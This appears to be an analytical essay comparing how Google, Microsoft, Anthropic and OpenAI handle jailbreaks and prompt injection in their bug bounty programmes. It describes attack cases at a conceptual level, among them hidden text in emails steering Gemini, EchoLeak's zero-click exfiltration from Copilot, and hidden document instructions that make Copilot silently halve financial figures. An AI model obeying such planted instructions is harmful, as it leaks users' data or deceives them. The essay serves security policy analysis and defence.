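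One of Google's examples is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a business's rating without its abuse systems noticing. Another is an app that lets people check which of their contacts use it but doesn't limit the number of checks, so a spammer could build a large database of users. Neither attack involves breaking into a system. Google offered up to $13,337 for such reports, depending on the attack's probability and likely damage. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $482,000 through the programme in 2025 for problems unrelated to AI.

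Like jailbreaks, these problems may have no complete fix, and it takes judgement to say how bad they are. Google warns that abuse reports can take longer to assess because its staff must study the motives and incentives of potential abusers. Its rules even partly address duplicates, because the reward panel can decide that several closely related reports deserve only one reward.

Google also distinguishes between a method and a single result. It will pay for a technique that gets fake reviews past its systems, but not for a report that one restaurant's ratings look fake. It could treat jailbreaks the same way, paying for a method that works on many dangerous questions and ignoring a single bad answer. The abuse programme shows that a bounty can handle slow, disputable and partly fixable problems, so the format argument doesn't by itself justify excluding jailbreaks.

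Google could instead point out that fake reviews mislead other people who use Maps, whereas pathogen advice harms nobody through the product itself. That would be a coherent reason to pay for one and not the other, but it concerns whose injuries Google will pay to prevent and has little to do with format. It also fits the spammer less well, because he gets his list from the app but sends his spam afterwards, possibly through another company's service.

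Google gained a more practical argument in 2026. On 1 October its open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports at 15 times its 2023 level. Duplicate jailbreaks would be harder to recognise than duplicate reports about ordinary software, where an engineer can point to a line of code.

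Google will also automatically publish reports that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 onwards and that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. This is reasonable for a software bug that no longer exists, but a jailbreak may keep working in a slightly different form or against another company's model. If Google paid large rewards for dangerous jailbreaks, it would need an exception to this policy. This seems a better argument against using a reward programme for jailbreaks than the one about metadata, although Google has not made it.

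However, Google loses some influence over when researchers publish jailbreaks if it doesn't pay for them. Researchers who want a reward for a flaw must give Google time to fix it before they publish, and Google sums up its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence". Someone who finds a jailbreak has no reward to lose by publishing it at once.

### The hidden text that Google declined to fix

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, reported a weakness in Gemini known as ASCII smuggling. An attacker hides text in an email or calendar invitation so that people cannot see it but Gemini still reads it. Google dismissed the report as social engineering, which means tricking a person, and declined to fix the weakness, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security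 flaw* (2025). The Android Authority article appeared on 8 October, two days after Google announced its new AI programme. Google's reply seems to have reached the press through FireTail. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, which draws on FireTail's account, quotes Google's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering".

This was an indirect prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, because the potential victim is a Gemini user who asks for a summary of a message that somebody else wrote. Both sides seem to accept that this user could be harmed, but they disagree about what would cause the harm.

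Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Markopoulos showed Gemini could give users false information, for instance by leading them to malicious websites. FireTail is more concerned because Gemini is closely connected to Workspace, where strangers can send people emails and invitations. Google holds that the harm depends on the user believing the message and acting on it, which TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes as placing the responsibility on the end user.

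Google has a point, since a stranger can already email lies to anyone. But a user who reads a suspicious email can see what is wrong with it. Here the lie appears in a summary written by Google's own product, and the original message looks normal because the user cannot see the text behind the lie, which makes it hard to hold the user responsible. According to BGR, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while DeepSeek and Grok did not. Some defence evidently existed, so Google could not have argued that nobody knows how to fix the problem.

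Whether the finding deserved a bounty depends on what it let an attacker do. Google's abuse rules, which still contained the 2023 table in March 2025, covered injections that victims cannot see, but only if these changed the victim's account or assets, which a false summary does not do. The rules also covered injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect users, but it is unclear whether a user's own decision to click a link would count. The new programme's phishing category is no more helpful to Markopoulos, because it requires an attacker to plant lasting web code on a Google-branded site where other users will encounter it.

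Android Authority made the more serious claim in its headline that the flaw could send a user's sensitive information to a stranger. If the hidden text could make Gemini do that without any mistake by the user, the attack would belong in Google's second-highest category, and calling it social engineering would be wrong. If it could only produce a misleading summary, Google's refusal was consistent with its rules, though those rules leave users to detect a deception that Google is much better placed to stop.

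## Microsoft: the test is harm to someone other than the attacker

Microsoft opened a bounty for its Copilot assistants in October 2023, the same month that Google published its first criteria for AI bugs. Microsoft treats jailbreaks much as Google does, but its decisions are easier to follow because it bases them on a published severity table. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) that Microsoft will deal immediately with a prompt injection that can harm other users. If the injection only makes the AI "behave slightly differently", he said, Microsoft will first ask whether it qualifies for the bounty.

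### The severity table

Microsoft (2023) published the table in August 2023 to supplement its existing severity ratings, which already covered many flaws in AI systems. For instance, Microsoft rates the theft of a model from a badly configured storage account like any other data theft. The new ratings cover attacks that work through the model or its training.

Microsoft's severity rating for a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. The rating is Critical if the attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to do something, such as click on a link, the rating is Important. An injection that only lets an attacker influence or manipulate the model's output gets no severity rating, and Microsoft lists it as a "Content-related issue" instead.

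Jailbreaks fall into this last group. A user who gets an obscene limerick or expert advice on growing a pathogen out of Copilot has manipulated its output but taken nobody's data. An email that makes Copilot send the user's files to a stranger is rated Critical or Important, depending on whether the user has to click on anything.

Microsoft applies a similar test to attacks on a model's training. Planting bad data in the training material is Critical if the model then makes decisions that affect other users, or generates content that they see directly. It is Low if the decisions and content affect only the attacker. The victim can also be Microsoft itself. Copying one of its confidential models by studying the model's answers is Critical.

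Microsoft does not extend this protection to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Getting Copilot to reveal its system prompt is out of scope, no matter how confidential it is. Microsoft seems to have changed its position, because in 2023 it gave the system prompt as an example of data whose sensitivity would determine the severity.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a slightly different view. According to a summary by the security company TecnetOne, OWASP says that revealing a system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself, but can matter if the prompt contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce a rule. OWASP also points out that attackers can often work out the rules by watching how the model responds. This supports Microsoft's position, since there is little point in paying people to reveal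 rules that others can infer, but the argument doesn't apply to a password that a developer has put in the prompt.

### Content-related issues

Paverd said in 2024 that Microsoft was concentrating on security issues but planned to think more broadly. In the severity table, Microsoft says only that it assesses content-related issues separately, using its responsible AI principles and approach. The table has no ratings for these issues and no criteria for telling serious ones from trivial ones.

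A researcher therefore cannot tell from the table how urgently Microsoft would treat the pathogen advice, or whether the advice would take priority over the limerick. Microsoft may well rank such reports internally, but in the table it makes no commitment about them comparable to a "Critical" rating.

### Accepting a report without paying for it

Microsoft accepts many reports that it will not pay for. Between 17 February and 18 March 2026, it ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Microsoft listed several kinds of submission that typically earn nothing, including prompt injections without "a security impact on users other than the attacker", attempts to leak the system prompt, and inaccurate or offensive content. But it told researchers that they could still report content-related issues through its security portal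 by selecting "AI derived harm" as the type of impact. Under its November 2024 rules for consumer Copilot, Microsoft also typically paid nothing for offensive answers but gave researchers a link for reporting them.

So Microsoft may investigate a content-related issue without paying a bounty for it. Even without the exclusions, a jailbreak would have failed the event's entry conditions, because submissions had to be rated Critical or Important and content-related issues have no severity rating. In February 2025 Microsoft had begun offering up to $5,000 for moderate-severity flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*. Jailbreaks didn't qualify for those awards either, which also depended on a severity rating.

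The difference in money can be large. Under its November 2024 rules, Microsoft offered $30,000 for a high-quality report of a Critical prompt injection in consumer Copilot and $12,000 for an Important one. The invited event paid $8,000 for a Critical prompt injection and $4,000 for an Important one, though it offered up to $30,000 for some conventional flaws in the same product.

At the 2026 event, Microsoft collected feedback inside the product and still let researchers claim a bounty. It asked them to press the "thumbs down" button under Copilot's answer, enter the conversation's identifying number, and then file a report with the same number through the security portal. Microsoft's engineers therefore got the information from the product's own feedback tools, which Google argues are the only tools that collect enough to diagnose what a model did.

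Microsoft also typically pays nothing for vulnerability patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Companies are always looking for better general defences against prompt injection, so a strict reading would exclude most of the attacks that the severity table rates as Critical. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend that, but the rules let it decide which attacks to exclude.

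Microsoft also fixes some flaws without paying for them. In April 2025 the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run system-level commands in the sandbox where Copilot Enterprise executes Python code. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the risk as medium, repaired the flaw and offered no bounty. A refusal to pay is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft thinks a finding is worthless.

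### EchoLeak

The test works well for a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers at the security company Aim found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to disclose the employer's data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot can read emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. An attacker therefore had many kinds of data to target.

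Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's record, lists a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the ratings behind that score, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high. The flaw scored less than GitLab's 10.0 because Microsoft judged that an attacker could do only limited tampering. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as Critical in its *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

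Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Adir Gruss of Aim told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

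Microsoft could assess this report without expertise in biology or an opinion about offensive language. One party could get data belonging to another, and Microsoft could retry the attack after the repair. The victim had done nothing wrong and could hardly have protected himself. Microsoft gives essentially this reason for treating indirect attacks as riskier than the better-known jailbreaks, saying that indirect attacks can give outsiders unauthorised access to privileged information.

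The "zero-click" attack still required the employee to be using Copilot, which came across the malicious email during normal use. Microsoft evidently doesn't count that use as interaction, which seems right because asking an assistant questions is what the product is for. "No interaction" therefore means no interaction beyond ordinary use.

### Four reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, made public four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. Two were prompt injections, one direct and one indirect, that exposed Copilot's system prompt. In the other two, according to TecnetOne, Russell got a restricted file type past Copilot's upload filter and ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases on the ground that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according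 to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

Mynavi News' Japanese article *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) reports that Microsoft told BleepingComputer, a security news site, that it had assessed the findings as out of scope under its published criteria. Microsoft said a finding can be out of scope because it crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't count as a vulnerability.

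These reasons fit Russell's findings fairly well. Microsoft's table explicitly excludes system prompts. Commands that run inside a sealed environment affect the person who typed them. OpenAI likewise regards running code in ChatGPT's sandbox as a feature. Russell would have had a much better case if he had escaped the sandbox or reached another customer's files.

The upload filter, which attracted the most attention, is harder to judge. Microsoft restricts certain file types for security reasons, so a filter that lets them in has failed. But the file arrived in the session of the person who uploaded it, and he already had it. The filter resembles User Account Control in Windows, because getting round it does little damage by itself. Microsoft's Windows bounties cover many protections of that kind, but the rules for the 2026 Copilot event had no comparable coverage. Russell could fairly complain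 that Microsoft's bounty rules are stricter for Copilot than for Windows.

He made a different complaint, that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. If another company's assistant can block them, Copilot's behaviour can't be an unavoidable limitation of language models. According to Mynavi News, some researchers attributed the findings to inadequate checking of inputs, which is an ordinary engineering fault.

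But Microsoft's stated reasons don't depend on whether the behaviour is fixable. By its criteria, a fault that harms nobody is not a vulnerability, even if it is easy to repair. The comparison with Claude suggests that Microsoft should improve Copilot, but it doesn't show that what Russell found could have affected anyone else.

### Weaknesses that become steps in a larger attack

A finding that harms nobody by itself may still help an attacker who can combine it with other flaws. Russell's indirect injection exposed only a system prompt, but it showed that text from somewhere other than the user could direct what Copilot did. An attacker who wants to steal files also needs to direct Copilot this way. Gruss described EchoLeak as a chain of vulnerabilities.

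Varonis, another security company, has since found two more chains in Copilot. One of them, SearchLeak, combined three weaknesses in the workplace version, and Microsoft patched it in June 2026. An attacker could steal sensitive data from a victim's emails, including login codes for other services, if the victim clicked one link. Dolev Taler of Varonis said the chain shows how AI can open new paths into systems by building on older weaknesses, Windows Central reports. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its maximum rating. However, Microsoft's severity table, which it describes as guidelines, would give only an Important rating to an attack that needs a click.

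The other chain, CoSnitch, is closer to Russell's findings. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, researchers started by asking Copilot about itself and ended with a way to leak users' sensitive data. The attack could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory of a user. The United Nations University warned that the instructions survived a password change and could influence later answers. Varonis reported the chain in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 as CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8.

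If Varonis had submitted only the opening stage, in which Copilot described its guardrails to the person asking, Microsoft would very probably have declined it, because there was no victim and the information resembles a system prompt. But that information helped the researchers find something serious, which is good evidence for the objection in general. None of these accounts connects Russell's findings to a completed attack, though.

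Microsoft's rules partly answer the objection. For example, Microsoft normally pays nothing for a URL redirect, a link on a trusted site that forwards the visitor to another one, "unless combined with another vulnerability to produce a more severe vulnerability". A researcher who combines bugs into a more serious attack therefore gets paid for the result. This is reasonable because nearly any odd behaviour could become part of an attack, but most never will. If a programme paid for behaviour that only might become part of an attack, it would also have to pay for an obscene limerick written by Copilot, since a user who can get Copilot to write obscenities may be able to get it to do other things.

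But under this rule, a researcher who has found one weakness and can't find the rest of the chain gains nothing by reporting it, and may prefer to keep it until they can complete the chain. Meanwhile Microsoft doesn't know about the weakness, and someone less scrupulous may find the missing parts. Microsoft could reduce this problem without paying for every fragment by keeping a record of declined reports and paying the original finder if a later chain depends on one. It already has a similar policy for duplicate reports, where it may pay the second reporter for new information.

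### False figures in somebody else's document

The objection about chains concerns later harm. Microsoft's test works less well for an attack that immediately harms another user but steals nothing.

Håkon Måløy reported such an attack to Microsoft in March 2026 and disclosed it on 28 July. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), the attack began with a Word document in which the attacker had hidden instructions. When an employee asked Copilot to draft a report and Copilot used that document as a source, it halved every financial figure in the draft and copied the hidden instructions into it, without notifying the employee of either change. When Copilot later used the report as a source for the next quarter's draft, it halved those figures too, even though the attacker's document was no longer there.

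The attack spreads only when an employee starts a new draft or edit with the infected document among Copilot's sources, either because the employee attached it or because Copilot found it in OneDrive. Måløy reported no case of real use. Still, a company could make a bad decision based on false figures, and its staff would have trouble tracing the error because the document that passed it on came from a colleague.

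Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. To fix it, the company blocked the wording of the original instructions and later moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy says attacks of this type still worked on the day he published. The Hacker News found no CVE entry or separate Microsoft advisory about the behaviour.

It is hard to say where this attack belongs in the severity table. The attacker obtained no data, but one could argue that Copilot performed a privileged action on the victim's behalf by editing a document the attacker had no right to edit, which would make the attack Important or even Critical. The more literal reading, however, is that the attacker manipulated the generated output, which would make it a content-related issue with no severity. Microsoft (2025) drew the same distinction when it explained indirect prompt injection, writing that an attacker can manipulate output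 in various ways and that only "some" of these could lead to specific security impacts.

The category would be a poor fit because the figures are not objectionable in themselves. The harm comes from somebody altering them without the employee's knowledge. Halving the numbers in somebody else's report is plainly tampering, which Microsoft's general definition of a vulnerability covers.

The literal reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If an attacker poisons a model's training data so that it shows altered content to other users, Microsoft rates the attack Critical, even if no one's data leaks. If the attacker shows a user the same content through a document, the attack may have no rating. A poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it, which justifies some difference, but the gap between Critical and no rating seems too large, especially for an injection that copies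 itself into other documents.

The wording of the bounty exclusions differs between Microsoft's programmes. In the November 2024 rules for consumer Copilot, Microsoft excluded injections that generated content "shown only to the attacker" or led to decisions affecting only the attacker. That wording would not exclude an attack like Måløy's, because the employee in his test was not the attacker. The exclusion at the 2026 event for workplace Copilot covered any injection without a "security impact" on other users. Måløy's attack does affect another user, so a bounty would depend on whether Microsoft considers false figures a matter of security.

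Microsoft has sometimes treated tampering with Copilot as a vulnerability. Its record for CVE-2026-42895, "Microsoft Copilot Tampering Vulnerability", gives the highest rating for damage to integrity and lists no effect on confidentiality, so a Copilot flaw doesn't have to leak data to get a CVE entry. The attack needed some action by a user. Microsoft has also warned that attackers who tamper with an assistant's memory could bias its advice on health, finance and security without the user knowing. It would be odd to treat that as only a content issue. The severity table would be clearer if Microsoft added a rating for injections that secretly alter what another user reads or writes.

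### People outside the product

Microsoft could make that change and keep its test, because the victim of Måløy's attack uses the product. But a person infected with a pathogen that somebody grew with Copilot's help is not harmed through using Copilot, even if he may also use it. He is therefore not one of the "users other than the attacker" whom the bounty protects.

The same applies to less extreme misuse. If a swindler jailbreaks Copilot in his own session, gets it to write a convincing fake letter from a bank, and posts it to a pensioner, she loses her savings, but no security boundary in Copilot has failed. If he instead hides instructions in an email so that her own Copilot gives her the false message, she might lose the same amount, but the attack now affects another user, and Microsoft would at least have to consider whether there was a security impact.

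Microsoft can defend the distinction as a division of labour. It assesses content-related issues separately, and its security staff would be poor judges of a laboratory protocol. It would also be unfair to hold a bounty programme responsible for everything people do with a product. The swindler could probably have written the letter without help.

That last point depends on uplift, however, which the test does not measure. The test is based on the victim's relation to the attacker, and the severity table is based on what the attacker gained and how many clicks it took. Neither covers how many people might be hurt or how badly. At the 2026 event, a researcher could earn $4,000 for a good report of a one-click attack that exposed a stranger's private data, but would get nothing for obtaining pathogen advice that was available nowhere else, even though the form has an option for "AI derived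 harm".

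## Anthropic and OpenAI: paying for universal jailbreaks in biology

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks that produce the kind of pathogen advice Microsoft's bounty leaves out. Each gives researchers a set of dangerous biology questions and offers a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward is $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI. Researchers don't have to identify a victim, but they must apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement.

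### Paying before the harm

Ordinary bounties also pay before any harm happens, but researchers can't safely demonstrate an epidemic the way they can an account takeover. If a company waited for evidence that pathogen advice had hurt someone, a better guardrail would come too late for the people who had fallen ill. According to NDTV, OpenAI aims to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them in the real world.

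The feared harm is also rare, so companies can't learn from many small cases, as they can with stolen accounts. Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that the guardrails work, because perhaps hardly anyone had tried. Most of the people at risk aren't users, so they can't protect themselves by changing a password or choosing another product.

Even a company that can read the conversations may be unable to tell what they would have led to. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as admitting that it "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would ever use the capability for a weapon. Anthropic also could not say that the scientists intended harm. An outside researcher with a working jailbreak knows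 far less than Anthropic did, so a rule that required proof of harm to the public would exclude practically every report.

The size of the possible loss matters too. If a jailbreak raised the chance of an epidemic with a million deaths by one in a million, it would cause one death on average, and $50,000 would be a modest price for preventing that. But nobody knows the figures, and one can justify almost any payment by imagining a large enough disaster, so the argument works only with some way to separate serious jailbreaks from the rest.

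In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. Their main worry is that a model could let non-experts do work that now takes an expert. They think the model would have to be reliably accurate to do this, because a novice can't check its answers. It would also have to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and give specific detail instead of general knowledge. A universal jailbreak in effect gives the novice a model without safeguards, so they don't get stuck at the next question as they would with a jailbreak that works for only one.

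Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, in which an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and partial information at the rest. If partial information were useless, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6 to the tenth power) of completing ten steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing twenty. They call their model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could look up some steps in a textbook and might already know most of the others. So although the calculation is a good reason to pay most for universal jailbreaks, it gives little reason to ignore narrow ones.

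### The first test: ten questions and 183 people

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". Anthropic already ran a private bounty for safety problems in its released models. The new one tested a guardrail it had not yet released, and covered high-risk fields including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic now has a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks.

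The guardrail was a pair of classifiers, one screening the user's prompt and the other screening the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To set a pass mark, Anthropic put the same questions to a version of the model without guardrails and had a model turn its answers into a rubric listing the key information a full answer would contain. Another model scored each jailbroken answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at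 least half the unguarded model's average, and the more answers passed, the more a report earned. For most of the test, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five, and the most successful participant passed six by combining several reports. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours". Anthropic paid a total of $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour.

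Anthropic had shown that it could make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, but the prototype guardrail was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

The test also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed at first to have passed everything, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is a discrete bug, like the configuration errors that the UK AI Security Institute found at OpenAI. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some answers earned points just for being long, and Sharma and colleagues thought the scores greatly overstated how useful many of them were.

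### A usable version and a public challenge

Anthropic then built classifiers that refused much less, this time for chemical weapons, and tested them automatically. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, it generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

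A determined person would adapt to the classifiers in ways a machine-generated list can't, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of how long the classifiers would withstand such a person. Anthropic got better evidence from 3 to 10 February 2025, when it invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

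Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, while the other two used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic decided to reward all four, and they shared $55,000.

The new classifiers weren't necessarily worse than the prototype. The questions were different, and entrants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question,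 but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

Still, a publicly available model faces attackers for much longer than a week. The challenge supports the view that companies can't prevent jailbreaks entirely, but it also shows roughly how much work it takes to find one. Hundreds of people worked for thousands of hours and produced one clear success and one doubtful one.

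### Newer classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a bounty on updated classifiers, tested first on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biology that people had found on social media and other public forums (Anthropic, 2025).

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the results of this and later campaigns, which used eight questions and had maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They called an attack high-risk if it passed more than five questions at the half-detail mark. The oldest system in their comparison checked prompts and answers separately. Its successor used a single classifier to check each answer together with its prompt. To save money, the next system screened all conversations with a cheap classifier and sent suspicious ones to a better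 classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries by participants | Attacks that passed all eight questions | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
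| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, and participants spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But the counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the production version were exactly as weak as the oldest system, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage system, one or none would turn up about half the time. (These figures assume that attacks turn up independently and at a constant rate.)

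Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The people most able to defeat a guardrail may not enter a bounty, so an empty result can't rule out success by somebody else.

The reduction in extra computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts it at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes these queries as harmless, though a few may have deserved a refusal.

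That average probably hides large differences between users, so it is a poor measure of how much the classifiers hinder biologists. People who ask Claude about recipes or tax returns will rarely trigger a biology classifier, but a virologist might trigger one every day. Sharma and colleagues had found that wrong refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Anthropic has since tightened the limits for its strongest models, and CBS News reports that Claude Fable 5 restricts "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", meaning those useful for both medicine and weapons.

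### The rules of March 2026

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the permanent form of the programme, which pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Researchers apply through a form, and those Anthropic accepts join through HackerOne and can report at any time.

Anthropic wants jailbreaks that are both universal and detailed. It defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets prohibited answers "regardless of the input prompt". In practice, the researcher must get answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares with accepted participants, so a jailbreak can count as universal for the bounty without working on questions about other topics, such as explosives. To count as detailed, the answers must reveal highly specific harmful information about biological threats.

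Anthropic sets rewards on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the final decision itself. For the recent campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues report that the company raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail, because researchers who could earn the full reward at the halfway mark had little reason to go further.

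Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model, with the same classifiers that ordinary users face, and may use it only for authorised testing. Anthropic previously gave participants credits to spend on its models, but some may have joined for the credits. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, they left out participants whom the classifiers had blocked at most 5% of the time, because these people might not have been trying to jailbreak anything.

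The confidentiality terms let participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or models, other participants' names, or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, use and publish whatever participants submit.

It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret, since anyone with an account could use it. There is less reason for secrecy once Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak, although a variant might still work on another company's model. Because of this secrecy, outsiders depend on Anthropic to tell them how well its guardrails perform. Anthropic has published a good deal, including about the successful attacks, but it chose what to disclose.

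One of the programme's stated aims is to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. It's unclear whether Anthropic pays anything for these reports, because it offers the $35,000 only for novel jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's series

OpenAI started later and has stayed closer to a contest. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), published that July, set ten questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT Agent. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with a single prompt from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI might also give smaller awards for partial success. It invited researchers it already trusted and also took applications.

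OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same number of questions and the same prizes, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. This makes the test more realistic because OpenAI also relies on account bans, so a prompt that could get all ten answers does not defeat the whole system if it gets the account banned at the third.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions from ten to five and accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The top prize was still $25,000. OpenAI keeps the questions confidential, so it is unclear whether having fewer of them made the challenge easier.

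On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and the higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. The reward for a universal biology jailbreak can now exceed the $30,000 base reward that Pogorelec reports for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, though it is still below the reward for the most exceptional security flaws. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard jailbreaks as minor, even though it excludes them from both of its public bounties.

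OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any of these rounds, how long they spent or whether anyone won. The larger prize could mean that nobody had succeeded and OpenAI wanted more effort, or that somebody had and OpenAI took the threat more seriously. Participants can't say which, because their confidentiality agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms are about as strict, but it has published results that let outsiders compare one system with the next.

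### How the format makes a jailbreak payable

OpenAI originally objected that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs. Neither company has overcome that objection for jailbreaks in general. They have instead chosen one task narrow enough for a bounty.

Staff can try a reported jailbreak on every question in the set and count the successes, without having to guess who might misuse it or how. A jailbreak that only produces an obscene limerick earns nothing because it doesn't get any of the questions answered. The company makes most of the difficult judgements about harm when it chooses the questions, so it can consult biologists once instead of for every report.

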